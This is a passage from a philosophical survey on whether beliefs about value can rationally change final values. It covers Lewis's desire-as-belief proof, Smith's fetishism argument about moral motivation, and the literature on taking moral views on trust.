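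Bradley and Stefánsson use the same weakness to refute the thesis without Invariance. In their example, your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving only her. But if your credence that it's good to save Ann is 90%, your credence that it's good to save both can't be 180%. If it were 95%, the thesis would make saving both only about 5% more desirable than saving one. With six friends in the water, keeping the desires in proportion would require your credence that it's good to save any one of them to be no higher than one in six. This example doesn't depend on the aunt's kind of evidence, so it also works against the simple causal version of the thesis.

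But some looser principles still face Lewis's problem. Russell and Hawthorne consider one they call Good News: if you learn that A is good, you should welcome A more than a trivial truth such as 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose you first learn that A is true and then that A is good. You are already certain of A, so you should welcome it exactly as much as 2 + 2 = 4, and the principle fails. It can hold without exception only if nothing good is ever true. Exempting whatever the agent is already certain of would stop this proof, but other combinations of evidence might cause similar trouble.

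Campbell defends the original thesis by arguing that Lewis misunderstood what Å would have to be. If the thesis is true, Campbell shows, a rational agent's credence that A is good must always equal her credence that something good happens *given* A. Because the second credence is already conditional on A, learning A can't change it, so the independence in line 5 always holds. Campbell says Lewis begged the question by drawing A and Å as two ordinary overlapping propositions.

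But Lewis had argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no proposition can have a credence that always equals a conditional credence of this kind. Campbell replies that an objection based on this result would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave in 1988, and that the result is controversial. But if the result is correct, Campbell has found another reason to think that the proposition Å doesn't exist.

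### Desire as expected goodness

The obvious way to avoid this difficulty is to link desire directly to the conditional credence instead of looking for a single proposition. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that V(A) = C(Å | A). In the story of the aunt's remark, both sides of this equation are 1/2 before and after the remark. Lewis replied that Price's thesis amounts to what he called Desire by Necessity, on which V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He did not try to refute that thesis. He called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form", because it would make all rational agents want the same thing in the end.

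Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives a version with degrees of goodness. He holds that a rational person desires a thing to an extent equal to its expected goodness. If Gᵢ says that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = Σᵢ i × C(Gᵢ | A)

This gives sensible answers where the simple thesis didn't. Suppose the box has a 99% chance of containing socks, worth 1, and a 1% chance of containing the python, worth −1,000. Its expected goodness is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so you shouldn't want it, even though it's 99% likely to be good. Saving two friends can also be twice as desirable as saving one, because degrees of goodness, unlike credences, can exceed 1.

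On Broome's thesis, Nora's beliefs about value affect her desires through her estimates of how good whole outcomes would be. If she becomes less confident that her family's high standing makes a world better, she will want that standing less. But she has no separate belief that "family honour is good" whose credence always equals the strength of her desire, and Broome insists that it's a mistake to look for one. Williams points out that anti-Humeans naturally want to say more than this, namely that believing it is good to give this money to charity moves someone to give it.

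Broome thinks Humeans should accept his thesis too. They disagree with anti-Humeans about what makes a world good, because they think people's desires ultimately determine it. Broome's thesis is therefore compatible with the correction argument but doesn't support it. If moral facts determine the degrees of goodness and Nora has always wanted whatever is good, she again keeps one final value, so the preservation argument doesn't apply.

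Even Broome's expectation thesis may be too strong. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it can be true together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. A defender can still hold the thesis in non-trivial cases, but only by giving up one of the other conditions.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, but Broome's formula seems to imply it, because learning A leaves every credence conditional on A unchanged. They solve this further difficulty by letting the outcomes that count as "good to degree i" change as the agent's values change. In their version, the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula, so anyone who accepts Jeffrey's theory has to accept it. But the thesis would also be true of Nora after the sect had changed her values, because she would then rank outcomes by her new devotion to its leader and desire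 things accordingly. They note that an anti-Humean can add that changes in which outcomes count as good to each degree come from changes in the agent's beliefs about value.

The correction argument needs that addition. Lewis's proof rules out the strict reading of the argument's fourth premise, on which Nora wants each thing exactly as much as she believes it is good. She can still conditionalize on everything she reads and desire outcomes according to how good she expects them to be, provided Nissan-Rozen's other conditions aren't all requirements of rationality. But the mathematics would be the same if her estimates of goodness came only from what she already cared about.

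## How a change of moral view changes motivation, from 1994

Lewis's proof rules out one exact match between desires and beliefs about value, but people's desires often change when their moral beliefs change. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith observed that this happens reliably in good and strong-willed people. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, thinks that internalists and externalists about moral motivation should both accept this observation. The two sides disagree about how to explain it, and whether such people change their final values depends on the explanation.

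Smith's example is a voter who supports the libertarians because he thinks that is the right way to vote. A friend convinces him that his values are mistaken, rather than just showing him that the social democrats would do more for them, and he then wants to vote for the social democrats. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, calls the voter Sam and supposes that he started out believing that people can acquire rights over natural resources without anyone else's consent, a belief he didn't base on any other moral principle.

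Many changes of moral view are less radical. In *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, Strandberg (2007) describes a woman who won't give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. If she learns that they won't and starts giving, she still has the same aim, which is to help people in need. Her case resembles Sam's only if she changes her mind about what makes an act right, for instance if she used to think it was making people self-reliant and now thinks it is helping people in need.

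Smith later explained that by "good and strong-willed" he meant people who reliably bring their motives into line with their moral beliefs and don't suffer from weakness of will or anything similar. That makes his observation nearly true by definition. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, suggests that externalists could treat it as a fact about whom we call good and strong-willed, with no need for a deeper explanation. But people like Sam do exist, and we can reasonably ask what happens in them when they change their moral views.

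### The fetishism argument

Smith's argument depends on an ambiguity in "wanting to do what is right". Lillehammer explains it with W. V. O. Quine's example, "I want a sloop". If the speaker would be happy with any sloop, his desire is *de dicto*. If he wants one particular boat, which happens to be a sloop, his desire is *de re*. Similarly, someone with *de dicto* moral motivation wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Someone with *de re* moral motivation wants particular things that are right, such as a friend's welfare, and needn't think of them as right.

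Smith argues as follows:

1. When good people change their moral judgements, their motives reliably change to match.
2. Externalists think that a moral judgement doesn't motivate anyone by itself, so they need some separate desire to explain the match.
3. Sam's *de re* desires can't explain it, because before the argument they were all for libertarian ends.
4. So externalists must say that good people have a standing *de dicto* desire to do what is right, and that their particular moral desires derive from it.
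5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their friends and children.
6. So externalism misdescribes good people.

To support the fifth step, Smith borrows an example from Bernard Williams in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. The man has "one thought too many" if, besides thinking that she is his wife, he has to consider whether morality permits him to save her. Smith thinks that a man who wanted to save his wife only because it was right would be making a fetish of morality.

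Smith's own, internalist explanation is that once the friend convinces Sam, Sam comes to want what he now thinks is right, without a general desire to do what is right producing the new one.

### Did Sam lose a final value?

If Sam has the standing desire, and all his other moral desires derive from it, he is like a version of Nora who has always wanted to care about whatever is really worth caring about. Voting for the social democrats is just a new way of serving his highest value, so the preservation argument gives him no reason to avoid his friend.

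But if Smith is right about good people, Sam used to care about libertarian rights for their own sake and no longer does. He has lost a final value, so the preservation argument applies in full. If he had foreseen the conversation, he would have expected it to make him help a party that he thought would violate those rights. So on the view of good people that Smith finds more attractive, moral argument threatens what they care about.

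Smith can still say that the change is rational. In his 2024 reconsideration of the book, he draws on an idea of Judith Jarvis Thomson's. On this view, a belief is correct if it is true, and a desire for something for its own sake is correct if that thing is desirable. Evidence that libertarian rights aren't desirable would then be a reason for Sam to stop wanting them respected for their own sake. This is close to what the correction argument needs, because Sam loses a final value for good reasons.

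However, those reasons bear on Sam's desires only as he comes to accept them. If he went on wanting something for its own sake after deciding it wasn't desirable, he would be incoherent. The preservation argument concerns the evening before, when he still believes in libertarian rights and is deciding whether to have dinner with a persuasive friend. His beliefs and desires are coherent then, and would remain coherent if he stayed at home.

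Lillehammer raises a different difficulty for Smith's internalism: people can be badly wrong about what is right. Someone might come to think that morality forbids an abortion even when both mother and child will otherwise die. On Smith's view, she would be practically irrational if this belief didn't move her at all. Lillehammer thinks that always following one's moral judgements, however terrible, could itself be a kind of fetishism. Similarly, if the sect changed Nora's moral beliefs, her motives would follow them as reliably as if a year of good books had changed them. So Smith's observation supports the correction argument's premise that values follow beliefs about value, but it doesn't show whether a given change is a correction or a corruption.

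### When direct concern is missing or comes too late

The husband in Williams's example doesn't change his mind, so his case is poor evidence about people who do. Lillehammer gives other cases. In one, a man who has always thought morality undemanding comes to believe that he must sacrifice everything he has, perhaps even his life. He has no direct desire to do this, but he does it because he wants to do what is right. In another, a woman who is temporarily indifferent to her husband's feelings meets someone charming at a party and decides against an affair only because it would be wrong. In a third, a father discovers that his son is a murderer, thinks it right to go to the police, and does so knowing that his son will be executed as a result.

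Accusing any of them of fetishism would be harsh. The father might seem worse if he *directly* wanted to send his son to his death.

Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, takes the example of the man who must sacrifice everything and makes him a devoted watercolour painter. His commitment to painting consists of habits, skills and emotions that have become part of who he is. If he could drop it as soon as he changed his moral view, we might doubt that he was ever committed. He can stop painting because he thinks stopping is right and still long to paint.

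The painter keeps his final value but no longer acts on it, so the paintings go unmade, just as they would if he had stopped caring. A change of moral belief can therefore stop someone from acting on a final value without removing the value. Nora, too, might go on minding insults to her family for years after she has stopped answering them.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999), whom Carbonell quotes, thinks that a new moral concern often depends at first on the desire to be moral and later becomes independent of it. She also disputes Smith's use of the word "fetish". In her view, someone who made a fetish of morality would hold rigid standards and refuse to discuss their basis, whereas a person who wants to do what is right, *whatever* it is, has a reason to discuss that basis.

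Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, adds two cases. Sean, like Sam, becomes convinced that he should vote for the social democrats, but the libertarians would be better for his finances. He decides that doing the right thing matters more, and votes accordingly. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on experts to tell her what is. Leafy vegetables usually are, but doctors advise people who take the drug warfarin to avoid those high in vitamin K. Because Haley's desire is general, she can easily adjust to such exceptions, and nobody would think less of her for not loving vitamin K for its own sake.

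Sean's case is persuasive, but Haley's is less so. A wife might mind a great deal if her husband saved her only because it was the right thing to do, whereas eating broccoli involves no other person who could mind the motive.

### Caring about honesty as part of being good

Smith's critics mostly agree that good people care directly about particular things, but they think good people also want to do what is right. A person may then value honesty both for its own sake and because it is right, which makes it harder to say what happens to their final values when their moral view changes.

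Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, explains how the two can go together. Helping the poor is an instance of acting rightly. It doesn't cause acting rightly as a separate event, so it isn't a means to it in the way that buying a ticket is a means to travelling. Similarly, a father who takes his daughter to the park because he wants to spend time with her isn't using the walk to get something else.

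Tenenbaum's example is Mary, who thinks she should always tell the truth and plans to tell her friend Larry that his poetry is juvenile. Her other friends convince her that sparing his feelings is more important, so she tells him she finds his poetry deep. She cared about both honesty and Larry's feelings all along. Her desire to do what is right, which used to favour honesty, now favours kindness. Mary has changed her priorities but hasn't gained or lost a final value.

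Many real changes of moral view may be like Mary's. Strandberg points out that someone who gives up egoism for a more altruistic view probably already had some unselfish inclinations. The preservation argument still has some force, since people usually do less for a value when it matters less to them. But Mary's standing desire to do what is right gives her a reason to accept that.

A harder case is Jane, who has never cared about loyalty to one's country but becomes convinced that it is morally important. Tenenbaum thinks she may be able to act loyally only out of her general desire to do what is right, perhaps while wishing she cared about her country directly.

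James Dreier (2000) built an externalist theory around such wishes. As Bosco describes it, a good person has a second-order desire to desire what is right. When she comes to think that something is right, this produces a new desire for it as a final end, not as a means. Similarly, if someone who wants to find work she can love succeeds, she loves the work itself, and not just the fact that she has found something to love.

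On Dreier's theory, a person's second-order desire is one of her present values, and it can give her a reason to welcome a genuine change in her other final values, as the preservation argument allows. But Tenenbaum points out that wanting a desire doesn't guarantee getting it, however rational one is. People who wish they liked Brussels sprouts often go on disliking them. *Motivational Internalism and The Second-Order Desire Explanation* argues that rationality requires the second-order desire, because having it makes a person's desires more coherent. If so, Dreier's theory becomes a form of internalism.

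Smith raised a further worry in a later reply to critics, which Tenenbaum quotes. He thought that if the desire to do what is right were the only source of moral motivation, good people would "positively eschew" any direct concern for family and friends. They would do so because such a concern might persist after their moral beliefs changed and then interfere with acting on the new ones.

In effect, this is a preservation argument on behalf of the standing desire. Someone who wanted above all to do what was right would have a reason not to become attached to anything in particular. Tenenbaum replies that her attachments are essential to her acting well. That seems true of people, since someone who loves her friends is more likely to notice when they need help. But an attachment could still outlast the belief that justified it, as Nora's concern for family honour might.

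### Why re-examine a basic moral belief?

Smith asked what happens after people change their moral judgements, while Aboodi asks why good people reconsider their most basic ones. He argues that they sometimes should, because even someone with true moral beliefs can meet good counterarguments or discover that people she respects disagree with her. She would be irresponsible to ignore either if something important is at stake and she has time to think.

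Direct concerns for particular things don't explain why anyone would re-examine their values. Wanting to promote equality gives a person no reason to ask whether equality is worth promoting. One concern may conflict with another. Aboodi imagines Isabel, who wants to minimise suffering and to keep her promises, and who could prevent a lot of suffering by breaking one. Her concern about suffering might make her wish that promises didn't matter, but if she concluded for that reason that they didn't, that would be wishful thinking. To re-examine the matter seriously, she has to care whether breaking the promise really is all right.

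Curiosity about the moral truth isn't enough either. If Sam were merely curious, he would have no reason to think about libertarian rights before the election rather than after it, or to choose that topic over whether states can own property on the moon. Good people first consider questions that affect what they are about to do, and Aboodi infers that they want to know what is right so that they can do it.

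If Aboodi is right, good people have a reason to investigate their own final values, while an agent that cared only about family honour would have no such reason. But his conclusion is about good people, not rational agents in general. He gives no reason to think that a consistent fanatic who never questions his cause is irrational.

Aboodi (2016), in *One Thought Too Few*, concedes that moral knowledge, or the process of acquiring it, might cause new direct desires without help from a *de dicto* desire. Nora could therefore start her year wanting to find out whether family honour matters, and finish it caring directly about the neighbours she used to feud with. She would have kept the same aim throughout but changed some of her final values. Judged by her earlier values, the change would have both a benefit and a cost, and the preservation argument doesn't determine which is greater.

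### Is rightness itself worth wanting?

Zhang defends Smith against critics who say that good people have both kinds of desire. One of them, David Copp, imagines a woman called Dena who cares directly about her friends and family and then also acquires a desire to do whatever is right. Copp sees no reason to think less of her.

Zhang answers with R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish, which is the investment of interest and attention in things that don't intrinsically deserve it. Bob, for example, has an erotic attachment to his shoe collection. He is a shoe fetishist whatever else he cares about, so Dena's love for her friends wouldn't clear her of fetishism if rightness itself didn't deserve her concern. Zhang argues that it doesn't:

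1. A good person's reasons for doing an act are the same as the reasons that make it right.
2. So if the act's rightness were one of her reasons, it would be one of the things that make the act right.
3. But an act can't be right because it is right.
4. So its rightness isn't one of her reasons, and it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

This is convincing when someone already knows what makes an act right, but less so when she is still trying to find out. If a stranger needs help, the thought that helping would be right adds little to the fact that he needs it. But Carbonell imagines a voter who doesn't know whether raising the minimum wage would be right, because economists who care about the poor disagree about it. She reads up on the subject because she wants to vote the right way. The reading is worthwhile because it may help her discover which vote is right, and this isn't circular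 because the reading and the vote are different acts.

Aboodi takes a middle position in a later paper, *The wrong time to aim at what's right*. He argues that the desire to do what is right is a less virtuous motive only when it would be better to act directly from something like love for one's spouse, or when aiming at what is right has practical disadvantages.

Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, thinks that both sides have missed a possibility. Suppose that any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce is a Big Kahuna burger. Jules craves a burger with those ingredients, but he has no particular burger in mind and doesn't think of such burgers by that name. He still wants a Big Kahuna burger. In the same way, someone could want to do acts of the right kind because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as right. Howard argues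 that this motive is better than wanting rightness as such, and better than that of Kant's shopkeeper, who wants to treat his customers honestly only because honesty is good for business.

Someone whose values are already right may well have Howard's third desire. But it doesn't help anyone correct mistaken values, because a person drawn to the wrong kind of act doesn't have that desire.

### Knowing what one ought to do

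A standing desire to do what is right would connect Nora's values to the moral facts, if there are any. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that the facts can't make this connection by themselves. He is discussing a 2025 book in which Timothy Williamson holds that people often state, and often know, truths about value that don't depend on anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane grants this but thinks it leaves the practical question open.

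Suppose you ought to kill one person to save five. Clarke-Doane says there is another property, which he calls "ought-twin", and that you ought-twin *not* to kill the one. You could know that both claims are true and still wonder which to act on. It doesn't help to say that you ought to do what you ought to do, because you also ought-twin to do what you ought-twin to do.

Externalists might reply that they never expected moral knowledge to motivate people by itself. Clarke-Doane answers that his point is about deliberation, not motivation. But a standing desire bears on the choice he describes. If Nora wants to do whatever is right, she will act on what she ought to do, while someone who wanted to do whatever was right-twin would act differently without being mistaken about any fact. So moral facts can correct Nora's other values because she already aims to do what is right, but they would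 not correct someone with the rival aim. Nora also has a reason to protect her aim, as the preservation argument implies.

Some realists would say there is no further question, because concluding that one ought to do something, all things considered, just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means here. If it means a factual relation, that relation has a twin too, and the question comes up again. If it means making a practical commitment, then a commitment rather than a fact has closed the question. He concludes that one can avoid the problem only by holding, as some expressivists do, that judging what one ought to do is already a way of deciding what to do.

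Clarke-Doane also doubts that people need moral knowledge to decide what to do. He thinks that to help a drowning child, it is enough to know that the child is drowning and that one can help, and he cites Smith's fetishists as a warning against looking for more. But the rescuer, like Williams's husband, has nothing to be unsure about. Nora does, because she might know every ordinary fact about her family and its feuds and still not know whether its honour was worth defending.

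## Taking moral views on trust, from 1999

If Nora can't work out whether family honour is worth defending, she could ask someone who knows. People settle most questions that way. According to the correction argument, what people value should depend on what they believe is worth valuing, and a trustworthy person's word is ordinary evidence for a belief. One sentence from the right adviser should therefore be able to change Nora's values as much as a year's reading would.

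Suppose she asks a retired magistrate whose moral judgement has impressed her for decades. She is 80% confident that family honour matters for its own sake, and she thinks he gets such questions right 95% of the time, whatever the true answer is. He tells her that it doesn't matter and gives no reasons. The probability that honour matters and he says it doesn't is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the probability that it doesn't matter and he says so is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. By conditionalization, her credence that honour matters falls to 0.04/0.23, or about 17%. If her final values match her beliefs about value, she should more or less stop minding insults to her family as soon as she hears his answer.

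Hardly anyone would expect that to happen, and many philosophers think there would be something wrong with her taking his word for it at all. If they are right, updating moral views may differ from updating ordinary beliefs, even if moral facts exist.

### Where Tartu is, and whether to eat meat

Davia and Palmira compare two cases in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (2015). Luc asks a friend who knows geography where Tartu is, and believes solely on her word that it is in Estonia. John asks a friend he regards as a moral expert whether eating meat is permissible, and believes solely on her word that it is. Luc has done nothing odd, but John seems to have skipped something he should have done himself.

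In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently noticed that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she talks to a friend she knows to be trustworthy and reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts it. In *Moral Testimony* (2016), Fletcher imagines that you meet a friend on your way to a boxing match. She tells you that the stadium is on 21st Street, so you head there. Then she tells you that it's wrong to watch boxing, so you go back to your hotel.

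Taking some kinds of moral advice is uncontroversial. If John wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, he can take a friend's word for which one that is, since she is only telling him a fact about charities. If he has to mark an essay by a student who has disrupted his class all term, he can let a colleague suggest the mark, because she isn't annoyed with the student. Sarah McGrath, who turned the contrast between Luc and John into a challenge to moral realism, sets such cases aside. She discusses *pure* moral deference, in which both people know the same ordinary facts and neither is more biased, tired or drunk than the other.

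Fletcher adds that the deference has to be direct. Suppose you already think that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and an expert on animal pain tells you that eating fish is wrong. You may infer that fish feel pain and then draw the moral conclusion yourself. McGrath describes a case that rules out this kind of inference. You have thought carefully about the death penalty and think it permissible, and you know everything relevant that your adviser knows. You then decide that it's wrong solely because she says so.

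### McGrath's challenge to realism

McGrath's argument goes roughly like this:

1. If moral realism is true, some people know more than others about the moral facts.
2. If some people know more, deferring to them should be no more objectionable than deferring to a geographer.
3. Pure moral deference does seem objectionable.
4. So moral realism loses some of its support.

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she mainly wants to show how formidable the puzzle is, and she doesn't present it as a refutation. She endorses one reply as the most promising but doesn't claim that it solves the puzzle.

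Expressivists like A. J. Ayer don't face this puzzle. If "Eating meat is wrong" only expresses disapproval, Eleanor's friend hasn't told her anything she could come to know. But Sliwa (2012) points out in *In defense of moral testimony* that subtler expressivists, who want to make sense of moral disagreement, don't have such an easy explanation. Allan Gibbard, one of them, even says that under the right conditions, the fact that someone else finds a norm credible counts in favour of accepting it oneself. Davia and Palmira argue that the challenge applies to every view on which the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask, including some forms of constructivism. Michael Smith's theory, on which all ideal reasoners would converge, should face it too, since some people are presumably better than others at predicting what ideal reasoners would want.

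The argument may also use "objectionable" in two senses. *Moral realism and reliance on moral testimony* (2019) holds that the inappropriateness of moral deference counts against realism only if realism predicts that deference is appropriate in the same sense. Reading a friend's diary is an excellent way to learn what she did last summer, but it is morally wrong. Similarly, realism may predict that Eleanor's friend is a good source of true beliefs, but it doesn't predict that relying on the friend is morally admirable. If Eleanor's fault is moral, it isn't evidence against moral facts.

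That is a good defence of realism, but it leaves a problem for the correction argument. If Nora could have a moral reason to ignore good evidence about honour, then evidence alone doesn't settle whether she should change her mind.

### Is there anything to learn from an adviser?

Fletcher sorts the explanations using Robert Hopkins's (2007) distinction between two kinds of pessimism about moral testimony. An adviser's word might not make moral knowledge *available*, or it might provide knowledge that it would be wrong to *use*.

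If there were no moral knowledge, no one could get it by trusting others. But Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that people who believed this should stop making moral judgements altogether. Eleanor's critics instead want her to make up her own mind.

A more modest worry is that moral experts are hard to identify, since moral expertise has no formal credentials and apparently sensible people disagree. Hills replies that Eleanor only needs someone with the experience and good judgement to be right about this question, even if they are sometimes wrong about others. Besides, if disagreement makes moral judgements unreliable, it makes Eleanor's own judgement unreliable too, so it gives her no reason to prefer thinking the matter through herself. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends a general version of this reply, arguing that all the main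 theories of how testimony justifies belief support the view that, in principle, moral testimony works like any other kind.

Davia and Palmira think the trouble comes from McGrath's restriction to pure cases. Two people are epistemic peers about a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Davia and Palmira argue that John and his adviser are peers once McGrath has excluded every difference in factual knowledge and mental fitness, and that it is strange to defer completely to a peer on any subject. If you are 80% confident of something and a peer is 20% confident, you might reasonably move to 50%, but nobody thinks you should move all the way to 20%.

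This explanation works only if John's adviser has no further advantage, such as a better grasp of the moral facts. Davia and Palmira say a critic of realism can't appeal to such an advantage, because that would concede that there are moral facts. But the critic claims only that there would be moral experts if realism were true, which doesn't require accepting that there are moral facts. Davia and Palmira also accept that moral experts may exist outside the cases they discuss, so their explanation doesn't cover Nora, who has good reason to think the magistrate's moral judgment is better than hers.

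### Understanding, character and being true to oneself

Even if the magistrate's word can give Nora knowledge, perhaps she shouldn't rely on it. Hills thinks that, ideally, people understand *why* their moral judgements are true and use that understanding to make them. Taking someone's word falls short of this ideal, though she doesn't think it is always wrong, since people with poor judgement may do better to follow someone else's. She thinks of understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a tax is unjust can follow an explanation of its injustice, give one in her own words, work out that it is unjust from facts about whom it hurts, and do the same for a slightly different tax. People usually acquire these abilities by practice, so they can't usually get understanding just by being told, as they can with knowledge.

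Understanding helps with new cases, and Hills thinks it also matters for the credit people deserve. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), she imagines that a very ill friend asks you to help her die, and that you do what your priest tells you is right. Even if you now know what is right, only the priest has responded to the reasons that make it right, and Hills thinks a morally worthy act is one done for those reasons. Markovits disagrees, arguing that when a patient takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it, the recommendation is surely a good reason, even though the patient can't explain how the medicine works.

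Fileva (2022) makes a stronger objection in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*. People often rely on moral intuitions they don't understand. For example, they judge it permissible to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley in one version of the story but not in another, and they struggle to explain the difference. Few philosophers object to that. If people may trust their own judgement without understanding, the lack of understanding can't fully explain why they shouldn't trust somebody else's.

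Still, Hills's view might appeal to a defender of the correction argument, because it explains why Nora should prefer the books to the magistrate. She could examine the reasons she found in the books, whereas the magistrate has given her only a verdict. A rational agent could then welcome changes to its values that come from reasons it understands, and be wary of other changes.

Hills builds on this idea to propose an account of moral judgements. An ordinary belief should respond to all good evidence, including a reliable person's word, given without reasons. She coins the term "ulief" for a state that also aims at truth and responds to facts, arguments and thought experiments, but not to bare testimony. Someone's saying that the tax is unjust is not a reason why it is unjust. Hills thinks that the moral judgements of virtuous people are typically uliefs. She allows that someone could believe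 one thing and "ulieve" the opposite, though something would be wrong with such inconsistency.

If Nora's values depend on uliefs, they can be false and can be corrected by argument. But the premise that rational agents don't resist updating on evidence came from the theory of ordinary belief, where conditionalization applies to testimony as it does to any other evidence. Nora has learned that the magistrate said honour doesn't matter, so under that rule she should take the statement into account. If a rational agent may ignore some good evidence when forming uliefs, the defender needs a separate argument about when updating them is required, because the comparison with the playing cards no longer provides one.

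Robert Howell (2014) thinks the problem with taking moral views on trust lies in the person's character. In his example, which Brick (2024) quotes in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, an app called Google Morals answers any moral question typed into it. As Hills reports his view, someone who relies on such advice may gain knowledge and act rightly, but virtue also requires a person's judgements, feelings and motives to fit together. Someone who has to be told that she should help the needy evidently lacked the feelings that would have shown her this. Even then, she may not be moved to help, and her new belief may have little connection with anything else she thinks. Hills replies that the same can happen to people who "just see" that helping is right but don't much care. She adds that a true belief taken on trust could be a first step towards better-integrated ones.

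Andreas Mogensen (2017) suggests instead that people dislike moral deference because it conflicts with being true to oneself. Brick found some support for this idea when he surveyed people's reactions to versions of Eleanor's story. Mogensen doesn't think this shows that deference is wrong, because he doubts that the ideal of authenticity holds up under serious scrutiny. His explanation does fit Nora fairly well. If she wants her values to be her own, she may distrust the magistrate for the same reason she distrusts the man with the drug, though less strongly, and still be happy to read. But being true to oneself is one more thing that people happen to value. We can include it among Nora's values in the preservation argument, but an agent that didn't share it could defer without being irrational.

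Fileva thinks all these accounts focus too narrowly on one believer and her beliefs. She traces the unease about moral deference to a commitment to collective moral practices, which she calls "collective moral governance". She thinks there is a presumption against deference, though it isn't always wrong. You can let a friend work out the tip just because you can't be bothered, but she thinks you need a better excuse for letting someone else work out whether something is wrong.

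### The case for taking someone's word

Karen Jones gave an influential defence of moral deference in 1999. Her example, which Hills quotes, is Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism and racism but is bad at recognising them. He can spot blatant cases, and some subtler ones once someone explains them, but he can't apply the explanation to new cases. When women he knows call some would-be members of their group sexist, he sometimes can't see why. Jones thinks he should accept what they say. If he waited until he understood, he would keep making mistakes because he is bad at recognising sexism.

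Sliwa argues that Peter's situation is ordinary. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's family, the less wealthy of the two, has offered to cover less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents to contribute more. They already know that his parents would happily pay, so they don't need advice about his parents' feelings. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust and do as she says.

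According to Sliwa, they have two good reasons to do this. They may be biased, since they will have to pay for anything their parents don't cover, and the friend may be better at telling what is fair. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, where a doctor must see many images before she can tell signs of disease from harmless blotches. Someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice with questions of fairness than an only child.

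Hills distinguishes testimony from advice, which people weigh for themselves and use to guide their own thinking. Sliwa replies that people should often stop deliberating once they have an adviser's answer. If Tom and Sara worry that self-interest is distorting their judgement, it may distort their further reflection too. Even ordinary testimony needs some scrutiny. A patient should question even a reliable doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache.

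Sliwa also has other explanations for the cases where taking a moral view on trust looks bad. Suppose Sam sees a child drowning and telephones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his expensive suit. His ignorance is disturbing, but given that he doesn't know, he should ask. It would be just as disturbing if a sexist had to ask a friend whether women are less intelligent than men, which isn't a moral question.

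Eleanor's case is different, because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat. If she had asked another equally reliable friend, she might have come away believing the opposite. Similarly, if half the experts thought an art collector's Monet was genuine and half thought it was fake, he couldn't settle the matter by believing whichever expert he happened to ask.

Fileva suspects that these explanations leave little room for good moral deference. Someone who has to ask about an easy question is to blame for not knowing the answer, and hard questions are too controversial for anyone's word to settle. But many questions are hard without being controversial. Tom and Sara find it hard to decide whether to ask Tom's parents for more money, but the public isn't divided over it.

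David Enoch (2014) argues that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so they have a reason to follow someone else's judgement if that person is more likely to be right. Suppose a soldier thinks a war is just and knows she is right about such things 60% of the time, while an adviser who thinks it unjust is right 90% of the time. If the soldier relies on her own judgement for the sake of her moral understanding, other people may die as a result. Fileva reports that Enoch thinks the reasons to get the answer right can outweigh any reasons against deferring when this much is at stake.

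Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, illustrate the downside of refusing advice with a shipwreck. Gillian lands on an island whose inhabitants are at war with one another and with all visitors. She meets one of them and can get away safely only by shooting him with her ship's harpoon gun, but he may mean her no harm. She has no time to think, and she expects more such choices. She can take one thing from the ship, either an e-reader that flashes a moral expert's beliefs onto her glasses or a pill that speeds up her own reasoning without changing its conclusions.

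Gillian knows the expert is more likely to be right. Someone who thinks expert testimony gives Gillian no reason for belief would apparently have to recommend the pill, even though she would then shoot more people she shouldn't. Reisner and Van Weelden find that very hard to accept. A milder pessimist can say that there is always *some* reason not to defer, but that the danger of shooting innocent people outweighs it. Reisner and Van Weelden think this milder view may well be true but isn't very interesting.

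Jones and Schroeter (2014) extend the defence from moral verdicts to moral reasons, and emphasise the drawbacks of denying that people can learn about these from others.

On the whole, the defenders have the stronger argument about belief. But their best examples are about people whose final values stay the same. Peter already cares about avoiding sexism, Tom and Sara already care about fairness, and Gillian already wants to do what is right. They take someone's word for what those values require, as Lonnie might have taken a doctor's word that he needed clear liquids and not milk. This kind of trust is compatible with the preservation argument.

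Sliwa acknowledges that her examples might show only that people can learn that a norm they already accept applies to a new case. She doubts there is a sharp line between this and accepting a new norm. But she agrees that someone who became a consequentialist because a friend said the theory was true would not have a justified belief, since the question is so controversial.

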